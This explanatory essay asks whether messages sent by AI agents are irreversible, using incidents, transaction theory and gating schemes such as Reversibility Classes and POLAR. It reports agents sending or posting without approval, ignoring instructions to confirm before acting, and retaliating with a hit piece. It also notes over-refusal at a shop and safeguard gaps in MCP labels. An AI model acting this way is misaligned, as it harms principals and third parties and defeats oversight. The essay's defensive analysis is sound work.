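# Treating messages sent by AI agents as irreversible actions

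## What an agent's message is, and what it means to undo an action

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to act, for example by sending email or editing files, as well as answer in text. Krebs on Security (2026) described agents as programs that can access a user's computer, files and online accounts and automate almost any task there. OpenClaw, an early popular agent, dates from November 2025. It is open-source and runs on the user's own machine. By autumn 2026, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) were offering agents to ordinary customers.

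A good part of the work people give AI agents is writing to other people, such as negotiating with a buyer, answering email or posting an update for colleagues. Some of these messages turn out to be wrong, private or unwanted. If someone can undo a message after a person has read it, an agent can reasonably send it first and fix mistakes later. Otherwise, sending a message is irreversible, like wiping a disk, and somebody should probably check it first.

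### A bank balance in a Slack channel

In October 2026 the tech founder and investor Shane Mac said on X that an AI agent had posted his personal bank balances under his name to his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. In *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*, Tangermann (2026) identified the agent as a Grok Bot, SpaceXAI's "AI teammate". The post, a "monthly financial audit", went to the executives' channel and itemised card payments and the home gym Mac was building in a barn, including the septic tank drains. When Mac confronted the bot, it replied that it was to blame and promised to delete the post if it was still up.

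*Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) connects the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer. The product is designed so that a user's bots share a computer and sign into the tools the user already has (SpaceXAI, *Introducing Grok Bot*, 2026), which may be how a bot that posts to Slack got access to bank data.

Deleting the post would have made the channel look as if the agent had never posted. If no colleague had seen the post by then, that would have restored nearly everything. But a colleague who had already read it would still know roughly what Mac has in the bank and what he is spending it on, and could now also work out that he wanted the post gone.

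A few weeks earlier, a user alleged that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their Gmail account without permission. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reported this as an allegation, and it should be treated only as one.

### From instruction to reader

A message starts with an instruction from the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The instruction can be very loose. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer tech, put Meta's agent Muse in charge of selling a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Grantham-Philips (2026) reports in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* that within a day Muse had agreed a sale and given the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer turned up late at night, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!"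 from Robb's account. Robb knew nothing about any of this. He had asked Muse to sell the keyboard, and Muse decided which messages to send.

The language model inside an agent can only produce text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request to a piece of software. For an email, the request includes the name of the sending tool, the address, the subject line and the body. An ordinary program around the model carries out the request with the principal's login, so the message can appear under the principal's name, as Mac's did. Some agents can also send messages without a purpose-built tool. SpaceXAI advertises that its bots can use websites that have no clean interface for software, much as a person would. On such a site, the tool call that sends the message may be a click on a button, which a safeguard that checks only for requests labelled "send email" would miss.

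The next step is delivery. An email passes from the sender's mail server to the recipient's, usually within seconds, which leaves a copy on a machine the sender doesn't run. A Slack post, apart from any notifications, stays on Slack's servers, which show it to everyone in the channel, so Slack can take it down for everyone at once. In the last step, a person reads the message. The recipient is anyone who can read it, whether or not the principal had them in mind.

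Each party along this path has a last chance to stop the message:

| Party | Last point at which it can stop the message |
|---|---|
| Agent | Before it issues the tool call |
| Principal | Before the tool call runs, if the agent has to wait for permission; after that, only if the sending service delays delivery |
| Program that runs the agent | Before it passes the tool call to the email or chat service |
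| Sending service | Before it hands the message to the recipient's service |
| Recipient's service | Before the recipient opens the message |
| Recipient | Before reading it |

After the last row nobody can stop anything, and what remains is repair.

People count on the principal's chance to step in, but in practice it is unreliable. Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it started deleting her inbox anyway. *AI agents behaving badly*, a collection of cautionary tales from the accountants' institute ICAEW, recounts that Yue had to switch off her Mac to stop it. It also describes how Jeremy Crane, a company founder, was watching an agent when it deleted data and could do nothing about it. Both cases concern deletion, but sending leaves even less time. Yue was quick enough to save part of her inbox because emptying it took a while, whereas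 a single email is gone before anyone can switch off the machine.

*[Correction to the paragraph above: the sources don't support the clause "and Yue saved part of hers by being quick", so it should be cut. The sentence should read: "An inbox takes a while to empty, whereas a single email has gone before anyone reaches the off switch."]*

Telling an agent to ask first only gives the model more text to take into account. An approval gate is more reliable because the agent must stop until a person allows the action. Digital Matters' *What Is Grok Bot?* (2026) lists sending, publishing, paying and deleting as the actions for which Grok Bot stops for approval, but Mac's balances still reached Slack.

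### Reversible, compensable, irreversible

An action is reversible if someone can fully restore the state that came before it. Moving a file to another folder is reversible because anyone can move it back. An action is compensable if nobody can undo it but a further action can make up for it at a bounded cost. A driver who backs into a neighbour's fence can't undo the damage but can pay for a new fence, and the price is limited. An action is irreversible if nobody can either restore the earlier state or adequately compensate for its loss, as when someone burns the only photograph of a grandparent.

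Much depends on what counts as "adequately". If the neighbour built the fence with a parent who has since died, a new fence may not make up for the loss, and the driver is badly placed to judge whether it does. Whether an action can be undone also depends on timing. A file in a computer's recycle bin is easy to recover until someone empties the bin, and a message is similarly easy to stop until it arrives.

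Rollback, which means returning a computer system to a saved state, is a good general way to undo an agent's changes to files and databases. The system saves a copy of itself before the agent begins, and an operator restores that copy if the agent makes a mistake. The operator doesn't have to work out what the agent changed, because the copy replaces everything.

But rollback covers only what the system controls. Suppose an agent edits forty files and emails a client to promise delivery on Friday. Restoring last night's copy reverts all forty files and, if the sent folder is on the restored machine, removes the email from it. The client still has the email and expects the goods on Friday. The principal may be worse off than before the rollback, since their records no longer show the promise.

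Deleting a Slack post works like a small rollback of the channel. The colleagues who read the channel are outside the system.

### Four things a message can change

A message can change what the recipient believes, what private facts they know, what the principal is committed to, and how much the recipient trusts the principal. Muse's sale of one keyboard changed at least three of these and probably all four.

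"Yep, I'm here!" gave the buyer a false belief. Undoing that means getting the buyer to drop the belief, ideally before the buyer acts on it. With a public post, the principal may not know who holds the belief. In February 2026, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library, turned down a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published an attack on the maintainer's character. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the maintainer's own account, describes an agent of unknown ownership trying to damage a reputation. Repairing the damage would mean reaching all the post's readers, and nobody can list them.

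A reader may also act before any correction arrives. At Meta, an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question from an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer publicly without approval. Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*, quoting The Verge, reports that the advice was wrong and that an employee acted on it. According to The Information, this made sensitive company and user data visible to Meta employees who were not authorised to see it. A Meta spokesperson said that "no user data was mishandled". A correction to the forum post could have fixed the advice, but employees would still have known any data they had already seen.

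Robb's address and Mac's balances were true, so there was no error for a correction to fix. Sending them was disclosure, which means making information known to someone who did not have it. Afterward, the principal can only ask the recipient to ignore the information or keep it private. How long disclosed information stays useful also varies. A bank balance is out of date within weeks, while a home address is useful to a stranger until the person who lives there moves.

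Commitments look easier to remedy. Muse accepted the buyer's offer, and the buyer relied on that enough to make the trip, whether or not a court would have held Robb to the deal. People have long-established ways of settling such commitments. The other side can agree to drop the deal, or the principal can go through with it or pay for the trouble. This is close to the case of the fence, at least when the sums are small.

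Trust can suffer even when a message is accurate, discloses nothing and promises nothing. Many people at OpenAI connect ChatGPT to Slack, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that staff really dislike it when a coworker's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with work they would happily do if the coworker asked (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is one executive's impression, but it describes a harm that deleting or correcting the message would not obviously address. Robb and the buyer eventually made amends, so trust can sometimes recover.

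The answer need not be the same for all four. Robb could have called off the sale with an apology and perhaps some money for the buyer's travel, but the buyer would still have known where Robb lived. A message can be compensable in one respect and irreversible in another, and it seems natural to classify it by its least repairable effect. That rule is strict, though, because almost any message gives someone information that they can't be made to forget.

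### Three views

Some argue that a message people can read belongs in the strictest class of actions, alongside permanent deletion, and that an agent should not send one without a person's approval. Others reply that people routinely fix bad messages with corrections, apologies and refunds, so the safeguards should depend on each message's stakes. A third view is that delayed delivery and recall tools can keep messages retractable long enough to catch the bad ones.

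These are compatible. Someone who thinks a message becomes irreversible when it is read has an especially good reason to want a delay before then.

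## The view that a message people can read belongs in the strictest class

The case for strictness is older than AI agents. In the 1970s, banks and airlines were moving their records onto computers that could fail halfway through a job. A transfer between two bank accounts takes a debit and a credit, and a crash between the two loses the money. Database engineers solved this with the transaction, a group of steps that either all take effect or none do. If every step succeeds, the database commits the transaction, which makes it permanent. If something goes wrong before then, the database aborts the transaction and restores the old values from a log.

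### Real actions

Jim Gray, who worked out much of this at IBM and later received the Turing Award for it, sorted actions into three kinds in *The Transaction Concept* (1981). A system doesn't need to undo an unprotected action, such as writing to a temporary file. It can and must undo a protected action, such as changing a customer's record. It can never undo a real action, such as operating a cash dispenser or an airplane wing. The paper also uses the myth of Theseus, who unwound a ball of string on his way into the Labyrinth and followed it back out. This undid his entering, but the Minotaur was still dead. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, Gray gave the plainer examples of drilling a hole in a piece of metal and firing a missile.

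These examples don't include messages to people, and the 1981 paper counts "conventional database and message operations" as protected. Gray was probably thinking of messages between programs, which a system can cancel as long as it controls both ends. In *Jim Gray at IBM* (2008), Lindsay, also of IBM, made a distinction that is more useful for this question, counting "messages outside the DBMS" (the database management system) as real actions. An email to a client is plainly such a message. Lindsay added that a further action can compensate for a real one, and the rival view starts from that point.

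Gray's rule is to postpone real actions. The database records the intended action in its log, finishes everything that might still fail, commits, and only then carries out the action. Each postponed action has a sequence number so that a restart after a crash doesn't repeat it.

An agent could work the same way. If it has to change a flight booking and tell the customer, it should send the email last, after the airline confirms the change. An agent that writes first and then finds the flight full has told the customer something false, and it can't undo that by restoring old values from a log.

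### The output commit problem

Gray's successors faced the same difficulty in systems of many programs that send each other messages and rely on rollback after a failure. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* why one program often can't go back alone. If the sender of a message returns to a state from before it sent the message, the receiver must return to a state from before it received it. Otherwise, the system would contain a message that was received but never sent. The second rollback can force a third, and in the worst case the whole computation starts again from the beginning.

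Programs can handle that, but a printer can't take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine can't take back notes it has dispensed. In the survey, "the outside world" means everything that can't roll back. Before a system sends output there, it has to make sure it can recover the state it sends the output from, whatever fails afterwards. This is called the output commit problem.

A person reading email is about as far into the outside world as anything can be. Suppose a sender emails a client to promise goods on Friday, and the sender's machine is then restored to last night's copy. The client still expects the goods, but the sender's records no longer show the message. If the client were a program, the fix would be to roll it back too, but a person can't be rolled back.

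This literature gives the strict view only limited support. Output commit protects against crashes, and it guarantees only that the system's records will match what it sent. A system that does this perfectly can still email the wrong person. The engineers had good reasons to put the safeguard before the output leaves, but they weren't trying to judge whether the content was good or whether a person should look at it first.

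### Why go by the kind of action?

If an agent asked only about messages that look risky, it would usually have to judge the risk itself, and whatever mistake leads it to write a bad message is likely to affect that judgment too. The bot that posted Shane Mac's bank balances to an executives' channel produced them as a monthly audit, and if it had rated the risk of its own post, it might well have rated it low. A rule that covers every message to a person doesn't depend on the agent's rating.

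The two possible errors also differ in how long they last, because an unneeded question takes some of the principal's time, while a harmful message sent without asking can't be unread. The argument is strongest for private facts and weakest for trivial messages, where an unneeded question may well be worse than the mistake would have been. But if a rule exempts trivial messages, somebody has to decide which ones are trivial, and the rule then depends on the agent's judgement again.

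This is probably the best argument for the strict view. It holds even if not every message does lasting harm, as long as nobody can easily and reliably tell in advance which ones will.

### Reversibility Classes

Waghmare and Sufi (2026) turned the idea into a working scheme in *Can You Undo It?*. They published the paper in November from Two Much Labs, a company in Singapore, together with software that assigns each tool call to one of five classes before it runs.

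| Class | What recovery would take | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a bounded cost, that reaches a state the principal accepts | Ask, or spend from a budget agreed in advance |
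| R3, hard to recover | Help from another person or an outside process, or effort without a clear limit | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing will do, as with disclosure or unrecoverable destruction | Never act alone |

A call takes the class of its worst effect, and a tool the software doesn't recognise starts at R4. The classes are based on what a call does when it works as the agent requested, so they don't cover tools that malfunction.

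R1 requires exact restoration, which has three conditions: somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the principal can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Deleting Mac's Slack post could meet the first two, but not the third once a colleague had seen it.

The rule is even stricter for disclosure. When an agent deliberately delivers content to outsiders, the call is R4 even if the agent can delete the stored message afterwards. An operator can lower the class of many other actions by writing down a reason, for example that the system saves a copy of a file before each edit, but no such reason can lower the class of a call while it remains a disclosure.

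An agent can still send email under R4 if a person authorises it. By default, the software asks about R2, R3 and R4 actions alike. The practical difference is that a principal can set a budget for R2 actions and let the agent act within it, but the scheme offers no such arrangement for R4.

The rule on disclosure is a premise, not a finding. Waghmare and Sufi ran recovery experiments on files, databases, browsers and the version-control program Git. All of these experiments used made-up material on local machines with no outside readers, so they did not measure what happens after a person reads something.

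The experiments indirectly support strictness, because undoing was unreliable even in private. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the file. In another, Git's documented way of undoing a commit (a saved set of changes) lost the markers of a merge still in progress. A closed browser tab with unsaved text in a rich editor came back empty in Chromium, Firefox and Safari. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that having an undo command isn't enough to justify letting an agent act alone. That seems right, and it applies more strongly to a message someone has read, because the command can't undo the reading.

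### How many tools end up in the strictest class

The scheme comes with a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents find and call tools. It classes 333 tools as R0, 31 as R1, 18 as R2, 39 as R3 and 115 as R4. R4 therefore contains about a fifth of all the tools, but more than half of the 203 that change anything. Not all R4 tools send messages. For instance, one runs commands that change a database, and it is in R4 because the changes are permanent by the time it returns.

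The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with AI assistance. To check them, Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, rated 148 and agreed with the registry on 75. Of the other ratings, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. Matching on about half is a poor result for a vocabulary that people are supposed to share, and the ratings weren't independent, since Sufi is a co-author and approved 139 of them in batches from an AI's suggestions. Waghmare and Sufi disclose this and decline to call the result a measure of agreement.

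The disagreement is uneven, though. Of the 34 sampled tools that the registry puts in R4, the strictest class, Sufi put 30 there too. Of the 31 in R1, Sufi left one there and moved the other 30 to a stricter class. The review, for what it's worth, mostly cast doubt on claims that something was easy to restore, partly because Sufi's assumptions about whether outsiders might see the change differed from those in the registry.

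### What the gate would have done in 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed recordings of past agent runs and counted how often their gate would have paused for confirmation. The 2,158 runs come from two public benchmarks. AgentDojo tests agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, and τ²-bench simulates customer service. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

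The version of the gate that Waghmare and Sufi tested tracks the session. Once the agent has read any data, the gate treats every later call that could carry data out as R4, unless the operator has approved the destination beforehand. They compared it with two simpler rules, one that requires confirmation before any call that writes something and one that requires it only before high-severity calls.

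| Rule | Approval points in 1,209 harmless runs | Attack actions stopped, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only at high severity | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before any write | 1,895 | 18 |
| Session-aware gate | 1,904 | 29 |

On the harmless runs, the gate would have produced nine more questions in total than the crude rule about writes, with both averaging about 1.6 per run. Waghmare and Sufi had hypothesised that careful classes would reduce the number of questions, but they report that the data don't support this.

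The gate stops more attacks than the crude rule, but only if visiting a web page counts as a possible leak. Attacks achieved their goal in 47 runs, and 29 of these successes could be traced to a particular action. The gate stops all 29, while the crude rule stops 18. The eleven extra all come from tasks set in a Slack workspace. Counting a visit as a possible leak is reasonable because a request for a page can carry private data in its address. If visits count as ordinary reading instead, the gate also stops only 18.

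The eleven cases are a useful warning that an agent can disclose something without using a tool that appears to send anything. The totals are less useful because the gate requires approval for everything from R2 up, so they don't show how burdensome it would be to require approval for messages alone. The study is a replay, so nobody approved or refused anything, and a real refusal might have changed the rest of the run. It also doesn't estimate how much harm the gate would prevent.

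### POLAR and the weakest step

Waghmare and Sufi assign a class to a single call, but the guardrail that Kang, Cho and colleagues built in *POLAR* (October 2026) gives a number to a whole sequence of calls. For each tool that changes something, a human curator writes down in advance how to reverse the change. Before allowing a call, the guardrail uses a program with no language model to search these notes and the current state of the database for a sequence of steps that would undo the call.

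The notes use five relations, each with its own score between 0 and 1. Here *w* is the curator's confidence in the note.

| Relation | Meaning | Score of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool exactly undoes the change | *w* |
| Bounded reversibility | The same tool can reverse the change while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | Another step makes up for the change at a named cost | *w* × (1 − loss) |
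| Irreversible consumption | The call uses something up for good | 0 |
| External side effect | Something leaves the system, such as an email or a handover to a human | 0 |

The score of a sequence is the score of its weakest step:

φ(sequence) = min φ(step)

In the main experiment, POLAR blocked any call that scored below 0.80.

Suppose a traveller asks an airline's agent to add a bag to a reservation, switch to a later flight and email a travel certificate. The curator's guide lists adding a bag as an example of bounded reversibility, and steps of that kind scored 0.99 in the experiments. The flight change is compensable, because returning to the original flight means paying a difference in price. Compensable steps scored 0.855 or 0.81, depending on the size of the loss, and this example uses 0.855. The first two steps together score min(0.99, 0.855) = 0.855, and the agent may go ahead.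 Emailing the certificate is an external side effect, which scores 0, so the score for all three steps is min(0.99, 0.855, 0) = 0.

Taking the minimum, though it may seem harsh, is better than averaging. In the earlier example, an agent edits forty files and emails a client a delivery date. If each edit scores 1 and the email scores 0, the average is 40/41, or about 0.98, and the sequence passes easily. More edits would bring the average closer to 1 without changing the promise to the client. The minimum stays at 0 however much reversible work surrounds the email, and the program can report the email as the reason.

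An email scores zero whatever it says, so "Your certificate is attached" gets the same score as a message with somebody else's passport number. This follows from the strict view, and it is also why the system's results are so mixed.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench with six fairly small language models in three settings (an airline, a shop and a telecoms company). They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and setting. Average task reward, the benchmark's measure of how well the agent did its job, went up in eight of the eighteen combinations. Most of the gains were at the airline, where four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18. The other two, which had done best without POLAR, got worse. At the shop, five of the six got worse, with gpt-oss-120B falling from 0.455 to 0.213.

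The blocked calls suggest why. POLAR blocked 1,745 calls, 833 of them because of an external side effect. At the shop, it mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers can have good reasons to want. An agent that refuses to process a return because it can't undo it isn't much use to a shop.

The gains are also hard to attribute to reversibility. In a separate airline test with one model, Kang and colleagues limited the system to recognising only exact inverses. The airline has no such tools, so the reduced version refused nearly every change. It gained 0.087, against 0.080 for the full version. Refusing almost everything worked about as well as reasoning about how to undo changes, possibly because these models made so many bad changes that refusing was often the better choice. Kang and colleagues also point out that task reward doesn't measure harm prevented, and that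 nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless.

None of this counts much against putting messages in the strictest class, because refusing outright did the damage at the shop. Kang and colleagues also wrote a version that asks the user for consent when it finds no way to undo an action, which is much closer to what the strict view recommends. They withheld the comparison that would matter most here because the archived results for that version conflict with the table they had submitted.

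### A message is "additive"

Both schemes need someone to describe every tool by hand. In practice, the program that runs an agent often has only the labels that come with the tool. MCP has four such labels, known as hints. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether the tool deals with an "open world" of outside entities. No label covers reversibility or disclosure.

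The destructive label is the obvious one to attach a warning to, and the Model Context Protocol project's official blog gives a warning before execution as an example of the label's use. The opposite of "destructive" in this vocabulary is "additive". The project's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, describes a tool whose destructive label is false as one that "performs only additive updates". Sending an email adds a message to somebody's inbox without deleting or overwriting anything, so an honest author who follows the project's advice to mark additive operations as non-destructive will mark an email tool that way. A program that warns only about destructive tools will then let the agent send an email without asking, even though it would ask before the agent deleted a draft.

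If a tool's author leaves the labels blank, the program should assume that the tool is destructive and open-world. The slightly perverse result is that an author who fills in the labels carefully removes a warning that would have stayed if they were blank.

The open-world label can fill part of the gap. An email tool both writes and reaches outside entities, so a program that prompts the user whenever both are true would catch it. Waghmare and Sufi did something similar when they translated the labels into their own classes. Any open-world tool that wasn't read-only became R4. A closed-world tool became R3 if it was destructive and R1 if it wasn't. Of the 481 tools they could compare, 118 got a different class from the one in their registry.

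In 85 of the 118 cases the labels gave the stricter answer, so they aren't simply too lax. But they gave a lower class to 25 of the 98 comparable tools that the registry puts in R4. They put 14 of those 25 in R0 or R1, where the suggested policy is to let the agent act. The registry's own labels are drafts, so some of these differences may be mistakes in the registry.

A tool that posts to a company's Slack could be classed as R1 without anyone lying. According to the blog, "external" can mean anything beyond the local machine or anything outside the corporate network, depending on where the server runs. Whoever sets up the tool could reasonably label it closed-world, because only colleagues can read the posts, and non-destructive, because a post adds something. Waghmare and Sufi's translation turns those labels into R1, which lets the agent post first and notify afterwards. In Mac's case,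 though, colleagues were the people who should not have seen the bank balances.

Even accurate labels have limited value, because a program can't verify them. The blog describes them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and recommends firmer controls where safety depends on the label. It also describes five open proposals for new labels or related features, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. None was part of the standard by the summer. The changelog for the 28 July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists nine major and twelve minor changes, none of them to the labels for destructive and additive tools.

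### The calendar edit that emails everyone

Many actions send messages as a side effect, which is a harder problem for the strict view than missing labels. Suppose an agent moves Thursday's meeting to Friday, and the calendar service emails all twelve invitees. The principal asked for a change to the calendar, and the agent called a tool for editing events, so it is unclear whether the action counts as an edit or a message.

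Reversibility Classes treats moving a meeting as an edit, even though the move notifies people. Under the current convention, a change that incidentally notifies people is classed by how easily the change itself can be reversed. An agent that moves a meeting from Thursday can move it back, so the notification doesn't raise the action to R4.

This is convenient, but it is hard to reconcile with the scheme's own third condition for exact restoration, that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Twelve people have received it, and one of them may have cancelled a train ticket. Moving the meeting back restores the calendar, but it sends twelve more emails and doesn't restore the ticket. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary between intended disclosure and incidental notification needs clearer guidance, and that a reviewer who counts every notification may assign a higher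 class. Sufi moved 30 tools out of R1, some of them perhaps for this reason.

POLAR has no special convention for such cases, so the score depends on the curator's notes on the calendar tool. If the curator recorded the emails as an external side effect that can't be undone, the edit scores zero. If the curator considered only the calendar, the edit can pass with a high score.

The convention makes sense because shared documents, support tickets and code repositories all notify people when something changes. If every notification made an action R4, an agent in an ordinary office could hardly do anything without asking permission, and the strictest class would no longer set any actions apart from the rest.

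Still, the distinction between intended and incidental seems to be the wrong one. The invitees learn the same thing whether the agent meant to tell them or the calendar service did it automatically. An agent can also write anything in an event's title and description. If it uses a calendar-editing tool to rename the meeting "Discuss Priya's redundancy", twelve people, possibly including Priya, learn that Priya's job is at risk. Changing the title back would be easy, but they would still know. An attacker who has taken control of an agent could do this on purpose by inviting an outsider to an event and putting stolen data in the description.

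A better test might be what new information the notification gives, and to whom. If people who were already coming to a meeting are sent a new time, a second notice can usually correct it, as long as it arrives before anyone has acted on the first. Text that the agent wrote, or a guest list that includes somebody new, is effectively a message, and on the strict view it belongs in R4 with the emails. The software could already make at least part of this distinction, since its rules can check the details of a call as well as the name of the tool. When an event has invitees, a rule could allow a change of time but stop a change of title, description or guests. It would still miss a new time that reveals something by itself, such as a routine review suddenly moved to eight o'clock tomorrow morning.

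## The view that a bad message can be put right and should be judged by its stakes

Suppose an agent emails a client an invoice for £5,400 when the agreed price was £4,500, and the client's bookkeeper opens it. An hour later the principal notices the mistake and sends a corrected invoice with an apology, and the bookkeeper pays £4,500. The bookkeeper may remember the first figure for years, but nobody is worse off.

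Cases like this are the best argument for treating messages as compensable. Someone who holds this view can agree that no one can unread an email and still argue that most emails don't need to be unread. The principal wants the client to pay the right amount and stay on good terms, and a second email usually achieves both. The strict view puts sending the invoice in the same class as wiping the only copy of a database, because neither can be undone. It seems more useful to ask how much harm the action does and how hard it would be to fix.

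This view also rests on simple arithmetic. If a principal spends a minute approving each of 200 invoices, and this catches one error that would have taken ten minutes to correct, the principal has lost more than three hours. The result changes if that error would have lost the client. Applying the view therefore requires some way to tell minor mistakes from serious ones, which is most of the difficulty.

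### Sagas

Database engineers have a well-developed theory of putting things right afterwards. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) looked at long-running transactions, which hold on to the records they use and make shorter transactions wait. They proposed splitting each long transaction into a sequence of short ones, which they called a saga, and letting other work run in between.

Once the early steps of a split job have committed, the database can't abort the whole job by restoring old values, because other people may already have used the results. Instead, a programmer writes compensating transactions. The database guarantees that either every step of the saga finishes or compensating transactions "amend a partial execution", which is a weaker guarantee than erasing it.

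Write *T* for a step and *C* for its compensation. If the fourth step of a saga fails, the system runs:

T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

For a holiday, T₁ might book a flight, T₂ a hotel and T₃ a car. If the fourth step, a train booking, fails, the system cancels the car, then the hotel, then the flight. The traveller then has no bookings but may owe a cancellation fee.

Programmers still build systems this way. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for cloud developers, warns that compensation may not return the data to its original state and that the compensating step can itself fail. Microsoft therefore advises making each step safe to repeat. This is easy for a refund, since a reference number lets the bank ignore a second request, but harder for a correction by email, because the client will notice if the same apology arrives several times.

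The theory also allows steps that have no compensation. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* describes a "pivot", the point of no return in a saga. Steps before the pivot need a compensation, and steps after it must be safe to retry until they succeed. Microsoft says that external side effects and legally binding actions sometimes can't be safely or meaningfully undone, and recommends delaying them until all the critical checks have passed. This is close to Jim Gray's rule of postponing real actions.

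Accepting sagas doesn't require believing that every message can be compensated, and some engineers in this tradition deny it outright. *AtomicFaaS* (2026), a design for undoing the side effects of cloud programs, gives a sent email as its example of an effect that can't be compensated. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* makes the slightly weaker claim that a system can't simply undo and forget bank transfers and shipping.

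### Compensating steps for agents

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, applied sagas to groups of AI agents that plan together. In their example, one agent reserves a flight and another a hotel. If the flight falls through, a language model that has forgotten the earlier steps may leave the hotel booked. SagaLLM pairs each operation with a compensating one and logs what each agent did, why, and what would reverse it. It also keeps a graph of which operations depend on which, and when something fails, it uses the graph to find the bookings it has to cancel.

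Chang and Geng describe the result of a failed plan as a compensated return to the original state. That is roughly true of a hotel reservation that someone cancels in time. It would be hard to say the same of an email, and their travel example doesn't test that case.

Somebody also has to know the compensating step. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for leaving this to prompts, which means a language model has to find the right compensating tool and work out its inputs, and may get either wrong. For an email, the inputs include the list of recipients. A correction that omits somebody who was copied in on the original leaves that person with the error.

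*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep running and remember things between tasks, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

The clearest statement that an email is compensable comes from Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*. They were interested in users who change their minds while an agent is working, and they put every action in one of four classes:

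| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file |
| Reversible | Another action exactly undoes it | Creating a file, then deleting it |
| Compensable | Nothing exactly undoes it, but a further action leads to an acceptable state | Sending an email, then a correction |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting unique data that has no backup |

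Zhai and colleagues agree with the strict view that a better planner can't unsend a delivered email. They prove that an agent can't avoid the cost of compensation once it has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the user's new instructions. As they acknowledge, the proof follows directly from their definitions, so it can't establish whether sending an email is compensable. That depends on the meaning of "acceptable". They call a state acceptable if it satisfies the user's revised instructions, regardless of what the email's recipient thinks.

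### Correcting the invoice

Their method, the Revision Absorber, would handle the £5,400 invoice roughly like this. The agent has taken four steps when the principal writes that the price should be £4,500.

| Step | Class | What the agent does about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the hours worked | Idempotent | Keeps the result |
| 2. Write a draft invoice | Reversible | Keeps the draft and later corrects it |
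| 3. Email the invoice | Compensable | Sends a correction |
| 4. Mark the job as billed | Reversible | Removes the mark |

The agent scans its record for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, and finds the email. It discards its own memory of everything from that point on, compensates for the email, undoes step 4 and makes a new plan with the right price. Zhai and colleagues count the cost as

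cost = compensation + abandoned work

which here is one extra email, one edit to a spreadsheet and two wasted steps. They prove that going back to just before the earliest conflict is the cheapest choice, assuming that going back further never makes either cost smaller. The client's time and opinion of the principal are not in the sum unless somebody puts them there.

They tested the method on StreamBench, a set of simulated tasks such as planning an event or sending a report to reviewers. In each run, the user's instructions changed just after the agent had taken its first compensable action, and the change contradicted that action. For example, the agent sends a proposal for an indoor dinner and the user then asks for an outdoor barbecue. A second language model scored the outcome from 1 to 5. These are the main results with the model DeepSeek-V3:

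| Response to the change | Quality | Steps wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Know about the change from the start (an ideal, for comparison) | 3.79 | 0 |
| Go back to the earliest conflict and compensate | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Compensate for everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Carry on with the new instruction and don't go back | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 |

Going back selectively did about as well as starting again and wasted far less work. Its advantage over ignoring the change is less certain. Going back scored much higher when the change narrowed the task, for instance by capping the budget (2.72 against 1.92), but no higher when the change only added something (3.60 against 3.63). When Zhai and colleagues grouped the results by the share of tools whose actions were easy to reverse, going back was clearly better at only one of four levels. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller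 model, it scored 2.07 and ignoring the change scored 2.08.

The agent that knew about the change from the start never had to correct anyone, and it scored well above the agents that did. This is decent evidence that sending a correction is worse than getting the first message right. We can learn little from it about how much worse a correction is in real life, because StreamBench simulates its tools. The scoring model could look at the text of each email, but no client read one and formed an opinion.

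### When the correction works and the damage stands

Real recipients can act on a message before it is corrected. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, list eight ways an agent's effects on the world can end up inconsistent with what it was trying to do. In one, which they call phantom compensation, an agent sends a supplier an offer, the supplier acts on it, and the agent then withdraws the offer. The withdrawal fully succeeds, but whatever the supplier did still stands.

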